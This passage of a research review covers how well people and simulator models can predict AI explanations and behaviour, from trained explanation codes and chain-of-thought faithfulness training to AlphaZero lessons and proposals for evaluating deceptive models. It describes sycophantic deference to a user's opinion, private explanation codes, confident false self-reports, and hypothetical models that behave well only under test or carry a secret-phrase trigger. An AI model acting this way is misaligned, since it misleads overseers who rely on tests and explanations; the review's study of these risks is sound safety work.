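| Highest attention weights | 93.0% | 89.3% | 76.5% | 72.0% |
| Explainer trained with the layperson | 98.5% | 96.8% | 93.5% | 58.0% |

On film reviews, people could predict almost every label from about three words. On SNLI, the layperson model scored 17 points higher with the trained explanations than with the attention method's, but people scored 14 points lower. This would be expected if the explanations had become a code that the layperson model could use and people couldn't.

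Treviso and Martins looked for codes by measuring how varied the chosen words were. When the explainer always saw the classifier's output, the layperson got 99.9% of film reviews right. If their entropy figures are in bits, the explainer's choices were only as varied as 13 equally common words, compared with about 670 for the attention method. But this check can miss a code, because on SNLI the trained explainer's words were as varied as the attention method's even though people could make little use of them.

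In the study that introduced leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), Hase and colleagues added a penalty for giving the answer away:

reward = α × P(output, given input and explanation) − (1 − α) × P(output, given explanation alone)

The probabilities come from the simulator, and α sets the balance between the two terms. If α is 0.5, an explanation that states the answer scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If the simulator instead gives the answer a probability of 0.9 with the input and 0.4 without it, the explanation scores 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25. The penalty also lowers the scores of good reasons that give the answer away.

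Hase and colleagues tried two training methods, one of which was unstable. With the other, only one of four changes in LAS was statistically significant, a rise from −15.83 to −10.08 on SNLI. Those explanations still misled the simulator, and the same model's score had varied by more than this increase when the researchers retrained it from different random starting points. The share of leaking explanations fell in one case, from 85.6% to 75.2%. Hase and colleagues warned that joint training might lead the two models to use language less like people do.

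*Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) reduced both dangers by hiding explanations during the test. It built on Pruthi and colleagues' method, in which a student model trains on some outputs with explanations and then predicts others without them. The explainer learns which highlights improve the student's later predictions, while the explained model stays the same. The explainer can only adjust the weight it gives each of the model's attention heads, the components that produce attention weights, so it has little room to develop a code.

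With 1,000 film reviews to learn from, students matched 83.4% of the model's labels without explanations, 85.7% with the best existing method and 92.6% with the learned highlights. On small photographs in 100 categories, the learned highlights added less than two points. Three volunteers ranked four kinds of image highlights by plausibility, meaning how closely the highlights matched the volunteers' own explanations, and the learned ones came first. The volunteers didn't try to predict the model, so the study doesn't show that people would learn what the students learned.

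### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a language model's chain of thought for helping a simulator predict its answer to a second question. The method has five steps. They took the first step once and repeated the other four for up to six rounds:

1. They create pairs of questions. In one version, the first question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the second is the same question without it. In the other version, a language model writes a related question. They keep only related questions on which the explained model and the simulator disagree, so the simulator can't succeed by giving its own answer.
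2. The explained model answers both questions.
3. The simulator reads the first question, the chain of thought and the answer, then predicts the second answer. It also makes a prediction without the chain, as a baseline.
4. If the chain led to a wrong prediction, an untrained copy of the explained model rewrites it, making up to ten attempts until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Training makes the successful chains more likely and the failed ones less likely. Chains that changed the simulator's prediction, for better or worse, count five times as much as others.

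In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered no before and after training, but would have answered yes if she hadn't given her opinion. Before training, the model called the matter minor in its chain of thought. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was wrong, then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." A simulator could now predict that the model would answer yes without the cue. The model still deferred to the user because the method rewards it for disclosing a cue's influence, not for resisting it.

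Hase and Potts scored the planted cues with a measure called the G-mean:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly identified)

A simulator that never predicts that a cue changed the answer scores zero, however rarely cues change answers. Training raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four datasets and by about 35 points on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. On SNLI, simulators detected 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement carried over to cues and datasets not used in training. Describing the test to a model in its prompt added about 11 points, compared with about 36 from training.

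With related questions, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points, and on MMLU it didn't rise at all. The SNLI results are detection rates rather than accuracy, but this difference doesn't explain the gap. If a cue changed 35% of answers, the SNLI detection rates would mean that accuracy rose from about 67% to 94%.

A planted cue is easier to explain because the model can see what the test will remove. When Hase and Potts put the cue in the second question instead, the model had to guess in advance which of six cues to discuss in its chain of thought, and a wrong guess did not help the simulator. Related questions can differ from the original in many more than six ways.

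In one example where training helped the simulator with a related question, the model was told that a man with a backpack was looking at white objects on the ground, and it had to decide whether it followed that he was hiking. Before training, it answered no because he might be on a street. The simulator therefore predicted a yes when the related question put him on a mountain trail, but the model still answered no. After training, the model reasoned in its chain of thought that he could just be standing there, which led the simulator to the right prediction.

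Training also helped little with cues against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. The G-mean rose from 53% to 57% for these cues, but from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. The two kinds changed similar shares of the model's answers, 18% and 22%. The model learned the training examples perfectly but could not apply what it learned to new questions. Hase and Potts suspect that this reflects language models' known difficulty with negation. They also found no transfer between planted cues and related questions, so a model that has learned to disclose one kind of influence may still omit others.

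### Training on behaviour from real conversations

Karvonen and colleagues used a wider range of behaviour, most of it from real conversations. They trained each model to answer yes or no when asked whether a proposed edit to the prompt would change its own behaviour. They used 36,824 examples for Qwen3-8B and 40,368 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B.

Both models improved on new conversations, including some from an automated tool that probes models for bad behaviour. None of the training examples came from this tool. Both models did about as well there as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger outside model that read the same conversations.

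The training also helped with planted hints, which it had not targeted. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted whether removing a hint would change its answer. Guessing would score 50%. The accuracies were calculated for this report from the published error rates.

| Model | Hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion about a dispute | 50.0% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
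| Qwen3-8B | Suggested exam answer | 50.0% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion about a dispute | 50.0% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Suggested exam answer | 59.0% | 72.0% | 79.5% |

Even after training, the larger model failed to report the influence of the user's opinion in 89% of the cases where that hint had changed its answer.

Judging a proposed edit has limited use, because anyone with access to the model can run the edit. An explanation that names an unsuspected cause would be more useful, so Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to write reports explaining their own behavior. Each report lists likely causes, the edits that support them and the causes that experiments ruled out.

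When asked why it had given an answer, the larger model correctly judged whether to attribute the answer to a planted hint 68% of the time after training, up from 59%, but the smaller model didn't improve. For other behaviours, the researchers gave the models' reports to five simulators of different strengths. Reports from the untrained models helped none of them. After training, the reports helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate than they were with the conversation alone.

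The trained models wrote confident, specific claims that were often wrong. These claims may help a weak simulator, which predicts poorly without them, but mislead a strong one in cases it would otherwise have predicted correctly. A developer who tested the reports only on weak simulators would have concluded that the training worked.

### Truer explanations or a more regular model

A simulatability score can rise after training because the explanations have become more accurate, because the model has become easier to predict, or because the explanations suit a particular simulator. Suppose simulators predict 70% of a model's answers without explanations and 75% with them, and training raises these figures to 80% and 85%. Explanations add five points in both cases, but the normalized simulatability gain rises from 0.17 to 0.25, because it divides those five points by the percentage of answers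 that simulators fail to predict without explanations, which falls from 30% to 20%.

Something like this happened in two of Hase and Potts' four tests with related questions, the ones on everyday ethics and law. Simulators improved there even without the chain of thought, because the model's answers had become more consistent. On SNLI and a set of questions about justice, the chain of thought became more useful, but its contribution rose only from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0.

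Rewarding a model for helpful explanations can also make its behaviour worse. Simulators rarely suspect a cue unless the chain of thought mentions it, so a chain can usually help them only when the cue has changed the answer. Giving extra weight to helpful chains therefore rewards the model for following cues. Hase and Potts found that giving these chains a weight above five could make cues more influential.

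In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) score how well a model's explanation agrees with its behaviour, then use the score to train either the explanation or the behaviour. When they trained a model's explanations of which requests it refuses, another model's accuracy at predicting those refusals rose from 36% to 92%. When they trained the behaviour to follow the stated rules instead, failures on a test of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. However, Pres and colleagues point out that a model that refused a request if and only if it contained the word "bomb" would be easy to predict but not very useful.

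Their clearest evidence that training can make explanations more accurate comes from a model that had learned to imitate flips of 100 biased coins. They rewarded the model for reporting biases that matched its own flips. On coins left out of this training, the R² between reported and actual bias rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula scored the reports, so the model could not have improved by exploiting quirks in a simulator.

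Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that explanations can also stay accurate as a model changes. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain how an earlier version of itself responded to cues, with a penalty that kept its behaviour close to that version's. Its behaviour still shifted slightly. When the two versions differed, its explanations matched its current behaviour 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the task, although it had trained only on explanations of the earlier version. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the earlier version better.

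Guo and colleagues tested whether answers and explanations depended on the same internal activity by copying activity from one input to another. The effects on answers and the effects on explanations had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 in the one trained without it. This suggests that the explanations came to depend on some of the processing that produces the answers, at least for the exam questions with hints used in this test.

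Researchers can test whether explanations are fitted to one simulator by giving them to simulators that took no part in the training, including people. People matter here because, in Treviso and Martins' SNLI experiment, the explainer's word choices worked far better for the simulator it was trained with than for human readers. Hase and Potts' chains are ordinary prose, which makes a private code between explainer and simulator less likely, but all their simulators were language models.

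## Simulatability of systems that are more capable than people or deceptive

In *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people usually can't predict exactly what a system will do in a field where it is more capable than they are. Anyone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player could play just as well by making those moves. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers couldn't play at that level, so they couldn't have foreseen all its moves. Unlike the limit set by a model's size, this one would apply however short the program's code was.

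Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts the argument to people working "without machine aid", since anyone with a copy of Deep Blue can predict its moves by running it. The argument also concerns only perfect prediction. Someone with a 90% chance of predicting each move would predict all 40 moves of a game only about 1.5% of the time, and a single error can lose the game. People might therefore predict a much stronger player quite well without playing nearly as well themselves.

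Predicting a system's outputs requires its skill only when producing those outputs is the skill. Someone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play chess well by copying them, but someone who notices that a medical AI recommends a follow-up appointment in every answer can predict that habit without knowing any medicine. In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, people can learn perfect play, so no program can be better at it than they are.

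People can sometimes predict the result of a system's actions better than the actions themselves. Deep Blue's programmers didn't know its next move, but they knew it would try to win. Arbital illustrates the difference with RandomBlue, an imaginary player that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities a person assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. If those probabilities are well calibrated, the person will predict both players' next moves equally well, but should expect Deep Blue to be much harder to beat. An unlikely move from Deep Blue suggests that the move has an advantage the person missed, while an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. A forward simulation test that scored only single moves would not measure the person's knowledge of which opponent is harder to beat.

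People have to know a system's aims to predict what result it will achieve. Deep Blue's programmers knew its aim because they had designed how it compared moves. Nobody writes a language model's aims in this way, so people have to infer them largely from its behaviour and may mispredict what it will do on new inputs.

Predicting whether a change to the input will alter an answer can also be easier than predicting the full answer. In Mayne and colleagues' yes-or-no tests, the strongest models' explanations raised average accuracy even though some of the simulators were much weaker than those models. A weaker observer can therefore learn something from a stronger system's explanations, at least when there are only two possible answers.

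### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

By the same argument, an explanation that let people perfectly predict a stronger chess player would also teach them to play as well as that player. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) had a more modest goal in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They taught four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, individual concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person.

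The researchers looked for concepts in AlphaZero's internal activity as it compared possible lines of play. They represented a concept as a list of numbers, *v*, one for each unit in a layer of the network, and solved this problem:

find the *v* with the smallest total size such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at each step

Here *z⁺* is the network's activity along the line AlphaZero chose, and *z⁻* is its activity along a line it rejected. The inequality therefore means that the concept is at least as strongly present in the chosen line as in the rejected one. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Keeping *v* small makes most of its numbers zero, so the concept involves few units.

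A concept also had to be teachable and new. To test teachability, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether it chose the final version's moves more often in other such positions. To test novelty, they checked whether the concept fitted patterns in AlphaZero's games better than patterns in human games. The teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest.

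Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and afterward solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so this was a small forward simulation test, with examples as the explanation. The totals in the last row were calculated for this report.

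| Grandmaster | Correct before the lessons | Correct after the lessons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lessons and two of four afterwards.

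The grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts, worse on two and the same on three. Schut and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how much chance affects an average) of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the usual formula can't give one below about 0.32 for this pattern of gains and losses. The improvement could still be statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

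The study also had no control group of grandmasters who solved the second set of puzzles without lessons, or after lessons on unrelated positions. The second set may have been easier by chance, or seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this last possibility but argue that top players already search for such moves. They call the result a proof of concept.

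The AI students did have a control group, which trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games and improved much less than the students that trained on a concept's positions. But the students that trained on a concept's positions also got better at random positions, so part of what they learned was not specific to the concept. The same may be true of the grandmasters.

Familiar chess terms may not be enough to explain very capable chess systems. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers encoded them with only 50% to 65% accuracy.

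### When a system behaves differently in tests

A capable system might also deceive the people testing it. Suppose a model that assesses loan applications follows the rules it explains when an application looks like a test, but uses other rules for real customers. Its explanations could let simulators predict every test answer but mislead them about every real decision. An average gain can hide rare failures in any model, but a much larger test wouldn't reveal this problem unless some of its inputs looked like real applications.

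In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), Evan Hubinger argues that behavioural tests are a poor way to check whether a model has safe aims. Such tests can work for abilities, because a model would find it hard to hide an ability while developers were training it to use that ability, but pretending to have good aims is much easier. Testers who look for deception also face a capable model that is trying to avoid detection, so deception may be easier to prevent than to detect.

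Hubinger proposes evaluating the developer instead. Before releasing a powerful model, a company would have to show that it understood what kind of model it had built and why training had produced it. The company could use any method to gain that understanding, but the requirement would become stricter as models became more capable. Hubinger expects the public to find this reasonable, since companies in other industries don't normally release powerful products they don't understand.

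Hubinger considers predicting a model an insufficient measure of understanding it, for two reasons. First, a developer could predict a model by training a similar one and watching what it does, without understanding either. Second, people who predict a model well on cases they can test may not do so on the dangerous ones. In an extreme example, a model misbehaves only when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen to be extremely hard to factor. Testers who don't know the factors can't write the input that would reveal the problem. Hubinger therefore wants any standard to cover the worst case instead of the average over a narrow set of inputs.

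In *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, Alex Turner (2023) proposed a test in which a government supplies prompts and developers must predict, without running the model, the probability it gives to each possible next word or piece of a word. Developers could use other AI models to help only if they could predict those models too. Turner hoped the test would reward companies for understanding their models and for building more predictable ones.

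The chess argument suggests how demanding the test is. Language models are already much better than people at predicting the next piece of a text, so anyone who could match a model's probabilities unaided could also predict text as well as the model does. Turner accepted that the test might be too strict, and thought that even a two-layer language model would probably fail it without serious research. Allowing more error would make the test easier to pass, but passing would require less understanding.

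Hubinger objected that the test would fail against a deceptive system. If the system imitates web text while it waits for an opportunity to act, developers can predict its output by predicting web text, without learning anything about what it will do when the opportunity comes. Turner replied that a model's exact probabilities probably reveal something about its internal structure, and suggested also asking developers to predict what happens after someone alters its internal activity, which would require more than knowledge of web text. But Turner agreed that passing the test shouldn't be sufficient for releasing a model. In March 2024 Turner withdrew support for the proposal, having stopped believing in deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might behave well in training so that it can pursue other aims later.

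Other commenters pointed out that a developer could cheat by training a model to behave simply unless a prompt contained a secret phrase. A reliably harmful model could also pass, because the test measures only whether developers can predict the model.

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Alan Chan suggests a less demanding version, in which developers predict whether a model will succeed at a task rather than predict its exact words. A regulator would take the results of a developer's safety tests, design further tests of the same kind, and describe the new tests to the developer in detail. The developer would then predict whether the model would succeed at each one, without running it. If the predictions were little better than chance, the regulator could ask for more testing or closer monitoring, or block the release.

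Chan proposes comparing the developer with people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and how much computing power went into training it. This comparison serves the same purpose as a baseline in a simulation test.

Underestimating a dangerous ability is usually worse than overestimating it, but if regulators penalised only underestimates, developers would have a reason to exaggerate. Chan also concedes that it may be better to run more tests and skip the predictions. Neither predictions nor extra tests would expose a model that behaves well in every test the regulator can run.

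### Whether tools that read a model's activity help

If a model's own account may be deceptive, developers could look at its internal activity instead. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this helps an AI simulator predict how an edit to a prompt will affect a model's behaviour. They collected the behaviours and measured their causes in four steps:

1. The explained model answered each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
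2. Claude Opus 4.6 looked for unexpected behaviour that occurred in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt.
3. Opus investigated each behaviour by editing the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways. After each edit, another model used the same yes-or-no question to count how often the behaviour occurred.
4. Opus then judged how well the experiments supported the proposed cause, and the researchers discarded the weaker investigations.

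Even the edits that made no real difference were plausible candidates, because Opus had selected them as worth trying. The correct answers came from the measured rates, so they didn't depend on whether Opus had correctly identified the cause.

In the baseline condition, the simulator saw only the conversation. In the others, it could also consult one of three tools up to five times:

- **An activation oracle** is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.
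- **A natural-language autoencoder** writes a description of the activity at a chosen point in the text.
- **A sparse autoencoder** breaks that activity into separate features, each with a short label.

The table shows results for 1,294 edits to prompts for Gemma 3 27B. The score is AUROC, the probability that the simulator rates a randomly chosen edit that mattered above a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

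| Information | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the simulators, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. The tools also did not help when the explained model was Qwen3-8B, or when Opus could consult them more or fewer times. Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but this did not improve the results.

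The simulators did use the tools, which changed Opus's answer on 8% to 16% of the edits. In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the simulator wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

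Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools usually described both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The causal link was explicit in the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for only three of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of those edits, but also for 30% of edits that made no difference, and these hints added almost nothing to what the simulator could infer from the conversation.

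The same kinds of tools had done well in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to have a hidden habit and then tried to discover it. For example, a model trained to keep a secret word may show activity related to that word even when the word isn't in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviours that usually had a cause in the prompt, so nothing in the model's activity looked out of place. They don't know whether the activity lacks the missing information or the tools fail to extract it. They suggest that finding it may require studying the model's parameters or the connections between its parts.

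Karvonen and colleagues defend the test as a substitute for cases where nobody can check the answer, even though anyone with access to the model could try the edits themselves. One such case is whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Developers already use these tools to investigate such questions. The researchers think people should trust a tool less on these questions if it fails when the answer is known.

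One reply is that the tools only have to suggest possible causes, which people can then investigate by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, without the tool's output, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, each model included the published cause among its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that identifying the correct cause is harder than listing possible ones.

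How far the result applies to deception is unclear. A model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested may be easier to detect than the cause of Gemma's mistake because, like the secret word, it could appear in the model's activity without appearing in the prompt. But detecting the suspicion wouldn't show that it had changed the model's behaviour, and the tools almost never revealed that kind of causal link.
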